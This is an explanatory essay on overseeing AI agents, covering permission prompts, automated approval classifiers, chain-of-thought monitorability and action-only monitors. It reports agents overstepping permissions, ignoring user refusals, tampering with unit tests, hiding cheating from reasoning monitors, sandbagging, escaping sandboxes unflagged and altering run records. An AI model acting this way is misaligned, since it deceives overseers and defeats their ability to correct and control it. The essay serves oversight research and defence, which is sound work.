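Even a well-drawn permission may not ensure that an agent's actions fit the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 67.3% were less likely to approve a request that didn't match the task, and 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files. Interviewees also cared whether they could undo an action. These were volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how careful they are, but their examples show where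 permissions fall short. One practitioner who wanted a single project changed gave an agent access to the whole workspace, and the agent used that permission to change other projects too.

Another user refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued in some other way. He could not tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. If the engineer refuses a command that would clear the accounting tables, she may mean "not with that command" or "leave those tables alone". Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify which they mean, and that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action.

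### Bainbridge's operators

Similar problems had appeared decades earlier in process plants and aircraft. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that automation leaves the human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and makes both jobs harder.

After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are", and clicking "approve" takes even less thought.

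To take over from a computer, an operator needs skill, which fades without practice, and knowledge of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. Even a well-practiced operator would still have difficulty checking the computer's decisions, because the company installed it to make better decisions than the operator does.

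### Does automated approval restore oversight?

One argument for automated approval is that the prompts were achieving little. An engineer who has clicked "approve" 400 times has probably not learned much about the repair. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than the company's policy states. Replacing the prompts with a classifier would then reduce oversight only slightly and stop more dangerous commands.

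She could use the time saved to study the agent's plan, or the few requests whose effects she could not undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Microsoft's argument that companies should refer only the higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Bainbridge also accepted that the response has to be automatic when a process can fail within seconds, which applies to an agent that clears a table in four seconds.

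However, the classifier checks whether an action is dangerous and authorised, not whether the work is right. The script that discards refunds would probably pass, because editing it is an ordinary change inside the project folder. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a similar failure in a biology laboratory. Scientists asked an agent for the average speed of a group of fruit flies, and it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had worked, and recognising it required knowing how the calculation should be done.

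Manual prompts at least showed the engineer the change to the script, but with automated approval she may see none of the agent's work until it has been blocked three times in a row, when she has to make sense of hundreds of steps at once. Passi and Singh add that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. They warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

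When users supervise less, the remaining checks also matter more, and outsiders can often see little of them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Thirty-seven clearly described how the system records an agent's actions, but only six showed where it pauses for a check, four described an independent checker, and two explained how to repair any damage. The systems may have had controls that the documents didn't mention.

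People also may not spend the time they save on closer review. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. Those users may have been more productive to begin with, but if auto mode caused the increase, people have more changes to review. *Habituation at the Gate* found that reviewers approved agents' code more readily the more of it they had seen.

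On present evidence, automated approval is better at stopping dangerous commands than permission prompts are as most people use them. That makes it a better restriction, but Anthropic's study did not measure whether it also helps people understand the agent's work. A company could test this by planting faults in finished repairs and checking whether engineers who had answered prompts spot them more often than those who had not. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends testing approvals in a similar way, by sending reviewers wrong but harmless proposals, which are blocked before they take effect.

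If the engineers' knowledge is fading, they could keep it up through practice, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. Similarly, the retailer's engineer could repair an occasional failure herself, even though the agent would be quicker. This is expensive, and hardest to justify when the agent almost never fails, but Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

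## Does penalising an AI's written reasoning hide what it is doing?

An engineer who no longer approves every command can still read the agent's chain of thought. If the retailer's agent writes, halfway through its repair, that the refund rows are breaking the tests and that it will drop them, she can stop the repair before it reaches the accounts. The company that trains the agent could also restrict its output by lowering its reward whenever it writes something like this, hoping that it would stop deleting the rows too. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues tried this. The model continued to cheat but learned to leave the cheating out of its reasoning.

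### Why models write down what they are doing

A chain of thought can be informative because the model needs it to finish the task, or because the model tends to write down its aims even when it doesn't need to. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call these the necessity and the propensity to think out loud.

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, a kind of neural network that writes one token at a time. To produce each token, a Transformer passes information through a fixed stack of layers, from earlier to later. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

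A model that has to write out its reasoning could still use ordinary words as a code nobody understands, but models learn from so much human writing that they tend to use words as people do. Reasoning can also be readable but leave things out, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score its readability and coverage separately.

A model doesn't need to write out its reasoning for actions that take little thought, so overseers can't count on seeing that reasoning. The retailer's agent might need written steps to trace a missing customer number through a dozen scripts, but it can delete the refund rows with one line of code. Even on a hard task, a model could write out the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally. As models get better at reasoning internally, they need written reasoning for fewer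 tasks.

Propensity covers some of these cases. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final result, so nothing directly discourages it from writing "Let's hack" in its reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues warn that a model could lose this habit once it has an incentive to hide something, and the habit sometimes fails without an obvious incentive. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI tests, models often left their cheating out of their reasoning. In some runs, a model considered whether a step counted as cheating and then took it anyway. AISI adds that models often described such steps as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules, in which case they would have had no reason to call the steps cheating.

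A model's written reasoning may reveal what it is doing because the model needs to write out those steps to complete the task (necessity), or because it tends to write them out even when it doesn't need to (propensity). Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed to the openness that researchers had seen. The difference matters for penalties because a model can easily leave out a sentence it doesn't need.

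### The OpenAI experiment

Baker's team trained an agent of the same class as o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI's reasoning models at the time. In each task, the agent received a partly written program and had to make it pass all its unit tests, which are short automatic checks on individual parts of a program. The agent alternated between writing reasoning and taking actions, such as opening or editing a file. It could earn its reward by finishing the program or by tampering with the tests, a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a loophole.

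At first, the researchers only monitored the agent, using GPT-4o with a simple prompt to look for cheating during training. One version of this monitor saw only the agent's actions, while the other also saw its reasoning. The version that saw the reasoning caught far more cheating and missed almost nothing that the actions-only version caught. During training, the agent found two cheats that worked in nearly all the tasks. Each time, staff noticed and fixed the flaws that allowed the cheat, and the cheating rate fell sharply.

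The researchers then compared a baseline agent, which received no penalty for its reasoning, with one that received a lower reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. For this comparison, the monitor saw only the reasoning, so that the researchers could study the effect of penalising the reasoning alone.

The penalised agent solved more tasks honestly than the baseline agent and cheated less often, but the monitor could detect almost none of its remaining cheating. A penalty can therefore reduce cheating overall while increasing the amount that goes undetected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1,000 attempts the baseline agent cheats 300 times and the monitor misses 60, while the penalised agent cheats 200 times and the monitor misses 190. Cheating has then fallen by a third, but undetected cheating has more than tripled.

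OpenAI published an example from each agent. The baseline agent wrote that it could define a function to skip all the tests, then added that function. The penalised agent's reasoning began "Nothing problematic here" and went through several possible causes of a bug. The only hint of what it would do next was half a phrase about adapting the test. It then replaced one of the checks with a line that does nothing.

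### Why the cheating continued

The rewards explain most of this. Suppose passing the tests is worth 1, honest work passes 30% of the time, cheating always passes, and the penalty is 0.8.

| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes nothing about it | 1 | 1 |

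Without the penalty, open and silent cheating get the same reward, so which one the model does depends on its habit of writing its reasoning plainly. With the penalty, open cheating gets less reward than honest work, which may be why the model cheated less. But silent cheating still gets the most reward, however large the penalty is.

A model can learn to hide its cheating without planning to deceive anyone. It makes many varied attempts during training, and some of the attempts that cheat happen not to mention it. Those keep their full reward while attempts that mention the cheating earn less, so training makes unmentioned cheating more common and mentioned cheating rarer.

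OpenAI notes that this kind of cheating could go undetected only because the monitor could not see the agent's actions. A monitor that also read the code might well have noticed the missing check, so the experiment doesn't show that the cheating would have escaped every monitor. It does show that penalising written reasoning can remove its value as evidence while leaving much of the behaviour in place. This is the clearest case so far of a restriction that destroys evidence, because the baseline agent, doing the same tasks, revealed its cheating in plain English.

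### Which penalties hide reasoning

In some later experiments, models learned to obscure their reasoning under pressure, while in others the reasoning stayed readable. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In this account, rewards for the result shape what the model computes, while rewards for the reasoning shape only what it writes. The reasoning should become misleading when an accurate description of the computation that produces a good result would score badly.

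| Relation between the two rewards | In training the repair agent | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Deleting rows passes the tests, and the agent loses reward for mentioning deletion | The reasoning hides the deletion |
| Orthogonal | Deleting rows passes the tests, and the agent gains reward for writing in capitals | None, since the agent can announce the deletion in capitals |
| Aligned | The agent gains reward for sound reasoning that leads to a real repair | The reasoning becomes more informative |

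Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks, planting a backdoor in code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. In the coin task, a penalty on length was enough to cause a conflict, and it led the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was reasoning about. A company that only wanted shorter and cheaper reasoning could therefore make its model harder to monitor without intending to.

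Training on rewards in conflict was also much harder, because models start with a strong tendency to reason openly. Some earlier experiments may have found no obfuscation because the pressure was too weak or too brief to overcome this tendency.

Two companies have since tested this by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded reasoning text while training some of its released models, and concluded that the damage was probably slight. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have about those models. Anthropic made similar mistakes more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its risk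 report, so protecting it was not a top priority. These cases are reassuring about small amounts of accidental grading, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when a company deliberately penalises incriminating reasoning for a long time, as Baker's team did.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that monitorability sometimes improves early in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They also found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, including its diversity, so a developer cannot count on it.

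### The 2025 position paper

Korbak and 40 co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI, agreed that reading a model's reasoning is a valuable way to oversee it and that developers could easily lose this ability. A penalty like the one in OpenAI's experiment is one of the ways they describe this happening.

Reinforcement learning on results could let a model's written reasoning drift away from ordinary English, since people no longer write or judge most of what the model learns from. New designs could let a model do long reasoning in internal vectors instead of text. Training pressure can also reach the reasoning indirectly. If a developer trains final answers to look good, the habit may spread to the reasoning, because the same network writes both. If human raters see the reasoning, they may prefer answers with more pleasant reasoning, and a later model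 trained on their ratings would inherit that preference.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results when they release a model, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy it. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. But they thought a small loss of monitorability might be acceptable if supervising the reasoning made a model much better aligned, and they warned that a firm commitment not to supervise reasoning could rule out useful safety methods.

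The recommendations have had some effect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed similar norms in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the EU's code of practice turns the requested report into a filing to the European AI Office. Public disclosure is still incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much reading the reasoning helps them. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four.

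### Can models control what they write?

At the end of 2025, the evidence on how well models could be monitored looked fairly good. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor and that reinforcement learning had not made them materially harder to monitor at the scale OpenAI tested. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI's write-up of the same study, reports that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

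A model might still hide its reasoning on purpose when it knows that someone is reading. To test whether models could do this, OpenAI gave 13 of them ordinary benchmark problems with an added instruction about the reasoning text, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain relevant words. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reports success rates from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

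Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, as did models when OpenAI told them they were being monitored. Control fell when models reasoned for longer. If a model had to keep a plan out of three separate stretches of reasoning, and had an independent 15.4% chance of succeeding in each, it would succeed in all three about 0.4% of the time. These low odds would not protect against a harmful act that needed only one short stretch of reasoning.

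OpenAI acknowledges that a model's ability to write in lowercase when instructed is an imperfect measure of its ability to hide a motive. A model could be bad at following that instruction and still be good at hiding a motive. The result was still encouraging, because a model that cannot avoid a few words on request would probably struggle to disguise an elaborate plan.

By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies controllability and how well models reason without writing anything. Models reasoned better without writing if, before reinforcement learning, they predicted unseen text more accurately, as measured by perplexity. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. OpenAI concluded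 that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The two OpenAI studies seem to disagree about reinforcement learning. In the March study, a small open model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten as training went on. But this was one model trained on mathematics, so the result may not hold for other models or training data. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards, as Xiong and colleagues found for monitorability.

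### Reasoning without written steps

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that in AISI's tests it could solve significantly harder problems than its predecessors without showing its reasoning, The Stack reports.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had measured the same ability in earlier models at about three minutes of human work, found that it was growing exponentially, and projected that it could reach twenty-five minutes by 2030. Redwood thought three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not to work out a long-term plan for gaining power. Solving a problem silently may also be easier than planning sabotage silently. Even so, Astra has weakened the argument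 that a model must write down any reasoning complex enough to be dangerous.

According to OpenAI's system card, the document it published about the model's safety, Astra's reasoning also contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, as *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes. Narayan also said, in the comments The Stack quotes, that Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* adds that Astra may shorten its reasoning disproportionately when a monitor is present. OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because its tests showed that the model was less likely to try to evade cybersecurity restrictions. OpenAI said it would not accept further losses "beyond a limit", but did not specify the limit.

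OpenAI does not attribute the decline to penalties on reasoning. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, who had been working at OpenAI, said the decline was a by-product of greater intelligence, not of a change in architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers evidence that improving a base model's perplexity reliably makes it better at working without written reasoning, though draganover thinks architecture can add to the effect. If Korbak is right, a developer could follow the advice from the 2025 experiment perfectly and still lose much of the evidence that written reasoning provides. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

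This weakens the case for leaving reasoning alone, because models need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks and there is less visible reasoning to protect. But it also strengthens the case, because the visible reasoning that remains depends more on models' propensity to write it out when they don't need to, and penalising incriminating text erodes that propensity.

### Leave the text alone, reward honesty, or penalise actions?

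A developer could stop the repair agent from deleting refund rows by penalising the deletion itself. A test that compares the number of rows before and after the repair would catch the deletion whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning. Silent cheating would then lose reward too, which no penalty on text can achieve. But this works only if the developer can detect the deletion without the reasoning, which is most useful when the actions are hard to interpret.

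Penalising the action instead of the reasoning doesn't solve this if developers find the cheating only by reading the reasoning. The agent then loses reward only when it writes about cheating, so training still favours silence. OpenAI's staff avoided this with the two widespread cheats by fixing the flaws that allowed them, so the cheats no longer worked whether or not the agent wrote about them. Korbak and colleagues suspect that even this could have a slow effect over many training runs, because developers fix the cheats that models write about and leave the others.

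Another option is to reward informative reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a training stage that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about what the model will do. If a reader thinks the agent is equally likely to repair the refund rows or delete them, reasoning that settles the question provides one bit of information, while reasoning that fits both equally well provides none. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model can't learn to satisfy one.

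The method worked on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor. The kind of damage seen in OpenAI's experiment may therefore be partly reversible. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. But reasoning can predict an action without revealing the real motive. If an agent writes "remove the rows that fail validation", the engineer knows what it will do, but she may not realise that it is discarding refunds to pass a test.

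In 2025, OpenAI recommended the third option, leaving the reasoning untrained. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) describes reading a model's reasoning as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, and OpenAI still aims to avoid strong direct pressure on that reasoning. This approach has a drawback, since the penalised agent in the experiment solved more tasks honestly. OpenAI accepts that light pressure can produce a more capable and better aligned model, but warns that a developer would find it hard to tell when the model had begun to hide its intent.

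Leaving the written reasoning unpenalised does not stop the cheating, so it makes most sense when the developer also penalises actions it can check independently. This combination seems the best default for a company that relies on reading its AI's reasoning. Rewarding informative reasoning could become a useful addition, but the evidence for it is new, and a developer should test it on kinds of misbehaviour not used in training.

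### Offensive and unfaithful reasoning

One objection to leaving reasoning untrained is that some of it will be offensive or contain material the company would never allow in an answer. OpenAI's reply is to have a separate model summarise or clean up the reasoning before customers see it, and to keep the original for monitoring. Customers then see less of the reasoning, but the developer has no reason to train the original to look acceptable.

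A mild penalty on offensive language might also do little harm. On Kaufmann and colleagues' account, it would be orthogonal to the reward for the result in most tasks, because an agent can describe a deletion without swearing. But Korbak and colleagues list training against offensive content among the pressures that could make reasoning less faithful. Developers who use a summariser don't need the penalty, so they can avoid that risk.

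The more serious objection is that reasoning may be unfaithful even when it isn't penalised, which would leave little point in protecting it. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete, but reply that even an incomplete one can catch misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed. They add that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

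Suppose the agent cheats on 1% of repairs, and a monitor reading its reasoning flags 80% of those and 2% of the honest ones. When the monitor flags a repair, the chance that the agent cheated rises from 1% to about 29%, high enough to justify a closer look. When it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Now suppose a penalty has taught the agent to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning, and the monitor flags only 5% of its cheating. An unflagged repair then has a 0.97% chance of involving cheating, so the engineer learns almost nothing from the absence of a flag. If she doesn't know that the monitor has got worse, she will still assume 0.2% and underestimate the risk nearly fivefold.

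## Should an overseer read an AI's reasoning or judge only its actions?

An agent can mislead a monitor as easily by what it writes as by what it leaves out. Suppose the retailer's agent is about to clear the accounting tables and writes that they are temporary copies which the nightly job will rebuild. If that is true, the command is harmless, and the engineer needs to know this. If it is false, the explanation could persuade her to approve a command that deletes a week's corrections. An overseer who never reads such explanations can't be misled by them, but also misses any useful information they contain.

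### Anthropic's reasoning-blind classifier

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode works without the agent's explanations. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that auto mode was checking agents' actions in many Anthropic products by November 2026. Before the classifier reads a session, the software removes Claude's prose, its descriptions of its commands, and tool outputs such as files and web pages, leaving the user's messages and the bare commands. Anthropic calls this design "reasoning-blind".

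One reason for judging only an AI's actions is that its reasoning could persuade the overseer. Claude might write that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier, or that a file definitely belonged to it, and the classifier could end up judging the argument instead of the action. This can happen even when the agent is honest, because an overeager agent that mistakenly believes it owns a file will sincerely make the same claim.

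The other reason is prompt injection, in which an outsider's instructions reach the agent, usually through tool results. If a web page contains instructions to send passwords to a stranger, the agent may follow them, but the classifier never sees the page. It sees only the agent's attempt to send passwords, which no user requested. A separate program scans the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

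Anthropic also tested putting Claude's messages and the tool results back into the transcript, which made the classifier worse at judging real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to sway the classifier. It gives no figure for the drop, and its published results for such cases cover only 52 actions. It also describes adding both kinds of text, so the drop could be due to a more cluttered transcript as much as to the agent's persuasion.

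A version of the classifier that received only the commands, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore needs some information about an action's purpose, which it gets from the user's messages.

If a user asks the agent to cancel a stuck job and the agent cancels job "abc123", a classifier that doesn't see the tool results cannot tell whether the agent looked that name up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out the tool results gives better protection against injected instructions.

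### What actions leave out

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect. An unauthorised action is often visible in the command itself, but an unsanctioned strategy may not be, as when an agent makes a permitted edit to a script in order to discard refunds. Korbak and colleagues value written reasoning mainly because a monitor can search it for an intent to misbehave.

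In experiments, reading an AI's reasoning usually helps a monitor a great deal. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors with access to the reasoning outperformed monitors restricted to actions. The advantage matters most when a weaker model monitors a more capable one. The same study found that giving a weak monitor more time to think improved its detection, and improved it more if the monitor could also read the agent's reasoning. *RSI Control* (2026) tested whether AI agents could covertly sabotage AI research. Monitors caught 91% to 99% of two agents' successful attacks when they read the reasoning and 64% to 87% when they did not.

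An agent that knows about the monitor is harder to catch. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) discusses an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. When the models did not know about the monitor, it approved 2% to 6% of their successful attempts. That rose to between 16% and 36% when the researchers told the models about the monitor and asked them to hide from it. The monitor still caught most of the successful attempts, and for most models, trying to hide also made underperforming less successful.

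### AISI's test of an action-only monitor

Monitors that read only actions have had less encouraging results. In December 2026, AISI published tests in which researchers had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, 凤凰网 reports. The figure was under 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model AISI tested, whose developer it did not disclose.

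AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The model refused to attempt an escape in 64% of the runs. When it did try, it escaped without being flagged 45% of the time, or in about 16 of every 100 runs overall.

The 45% also differs from the monitor's miss rate because it counts only attempts in which the model both escaped and avoided an alarm. The other 55% includes attempts in which the model failed to escape. Some of the increase since earlier models may therefore come from greater skill at escaping rather than a less effective monitor.

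Because the researchers asked the model to escape, the test measures its ability to do so rather than its tendency to. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's test, Siren, comes closer to measuring tendency. It gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

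The monitor did much better on difficult escapes, and flagged nearly all of those that needed the most complex actions. This is probably because a longer escape gives the monitor more to notice. If each step had an independent 20% chance of raising an alarm, a ten-step escape would raise at least one 89% of the time. Strengthening a sandbox may therefore also help the monitor, by forcing the agent to take more steps that the monitor can see.

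### Do explanations help people judge an AI?

Researchers studied how an AI's explanations affect people long before anyone built AI monitors to read them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews as positive or negative and answer law school admission test questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some people also saw explanations, such as highlights on the words that most influenced the AI. The advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

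Accepting more of an AI's advice can raise a person's average score if the AI is usually right, but it doesn't help an overseer, whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

For *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. People followed wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check. When the maze was easy, the explanation made little difference. People seem to check an explanation when that takes less effort than solving the problem themselves.

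Fluent explanations from language models are often hard to check. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared people who checked facts using a model's explanations with people who used search results. Those using explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Giving them arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance.

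Training a model to win people's approval can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers from before and after this training. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming tasks.

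AI monitors have a similar weakness. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) gave monitors a set of principles and a model's answer, then selected the cases where the monitor correctly judged that the answer broke the principles. In some of these cases, the monitor changed its verdict to "compliant" when it could also read the model's reasoning, which defended the answer. This is cleaner evidence of persuasion than Anthropic's comparison because only the reasoning was added.

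Having a small monitor pass difficult cases to a larger one doesn't help if the small monitor is persuaded by the argument, because it then has no reason to pass the case on. According to the paper, running a large reasoning model on everything would be too expensive. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that includes an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a human response. In any such system, later layers add little protection against persuasion if they review only what an earlier layer flagged as suspicious.

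Outside the laboratory, the bad argument may be simple. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like this one could make monitoring harder, and they found similar results in models from other companies. A monitor that accepted Mythos 5's premise would have had little reason to object to the attack, while one that saw only the actions would have had to decide for itself whether the people targeted were real.

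### Records that an agent could change

An overseer who ignores everything the agent says about itself still depends on a record of what it did. Writing for METR in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that anyone who treats an AI as a possible adversary should treat its transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, a computer security term for any data that an attacker could have written. The developers of a bank's website, for instance, have to assume that text typed into a form may be an attempt to break the site. A monitor reading a transcript likewise has to treat the text as a possible attempt to subvert it.

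Rein concludes that the systems that record and display an agent's behaviour are security-critical infrastructure. A company would then have to protect its logging software as carefully as the systems it logs. In the retailer's case, the database server could keep its own list of the commands it received, somewhere the agent cannot write. The engineer could compare that list with the agent's transcript, and a command that appeared in only one would be a reason to stop the job. Her ability to understand the agent would then depend partly on a restriction that keeps it from changing the server's list.

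The falsified transcripts in the OpenAI breach showed that the danger is real. An unreliable log harms both live monitoring and the investigation of an incident afterwards, which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish in *Loss of Oversight*. It matters to investigators because they may have nothing except the log.

So far, agents have been poor at hiding what they did. Rein notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. When an OpenAI agent reached an external chatbot, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, so most of the delay in that case came after detection.

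Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful agents was eligible for monitoring. METR also found weaknesses that agents could have used to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored. OpenAI has since said that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. At 75% coverage, even a perfect monitor would miss a quarter of the misbehaviour if it were spread evenly across all traffic, and more if agents misbehaved mostly in unmonitored traffic.

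### Using both kinds of monitor

A company can use both kinds of monitor. Anthropic describes its classifier as complementary to a monitor that reads reasoning. A model's actions may break a rule even when it hides its intent, and its reasoning may reveal its intent even when its actions look harmless. The repair job has examples of both, and of cases where neither monitor helps.

| What happens | Monitor that reads only actions | Monitor that reads reasoning |
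|---|---|---|
| The agent argues that the accounting tables are disposable, then tries to clear them | Likely to flag the command | May accept the argument |
| The agent plans to get rid of the refunds so that the tests pass, then makes an ordinary edit | Likely to miss it | Likely to flag the plan |
| The agent sincerely takes the refunds for faulty rows and removes them | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it |
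| The session never reaches the monitoring system | Misses it | Misses it |

How much a second monitor helps depends on how often it misses the same harmful actions as the first. Suppose the action monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and the reasoning monitor misses 25%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 5%. If the reasoning monitor misses everything the action monitor misses, the pair still misses 20%, the same as the action monitor alone.

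The results also depend on what the company does when the monitors disagree. If their misses are independent, stopping the agent when either monitor objects would catch 95% of the harmful actions, while stopping it only when both object would catch 60%. But if each monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, acting on either objection could produce up to 400 false alarms in 10,000 harmless actions, compared with 200 from one monitor. Requiring both to object reduces false alarms, but it also lets an agent cancel the action monitor's objection by persuading the other monitor.

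A better rule is to let the reasoning monitor raise an alarm but never cancel one. An agent has little to gain from falsely writing that it plans to delete refunds, so an admission is fairly strong evidence, but excuses are weak evidence because they are easy to make up. The action monitor will raise some false alarms because it lacks context, as with job "abc123". The overseer can settle those by looking up who owns the job instead of taking the agent's word for it. The agent's explanation still helps her decide what to look up, much as the explanations in the maze experiments helped people who could check them.

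Two monitors are likely to fail together when they share a weakness, such as reading the same altered log or running on the same model and overlooking the same things. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from a model's computation to its reasoning, then to its actions and the monitor, with limits at each link. Recording evidence separately helps prevent one failure from disabling both monitors. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own run records, their reasoning remained transparent, so a monitor that read it could have caught an attempt to tamper with the other monitor's evidence.

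A company can measure the overlap by planting harmless examples of misbehaviour and counting how many both monitors miss. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to publish a related figure, the "uplift", which is how much reading the reasoning improves a monitor. Some of the planted examples should come with a persuasive excuse, because an average improvement can hide cases where reading the reasoning made the monitor worse.

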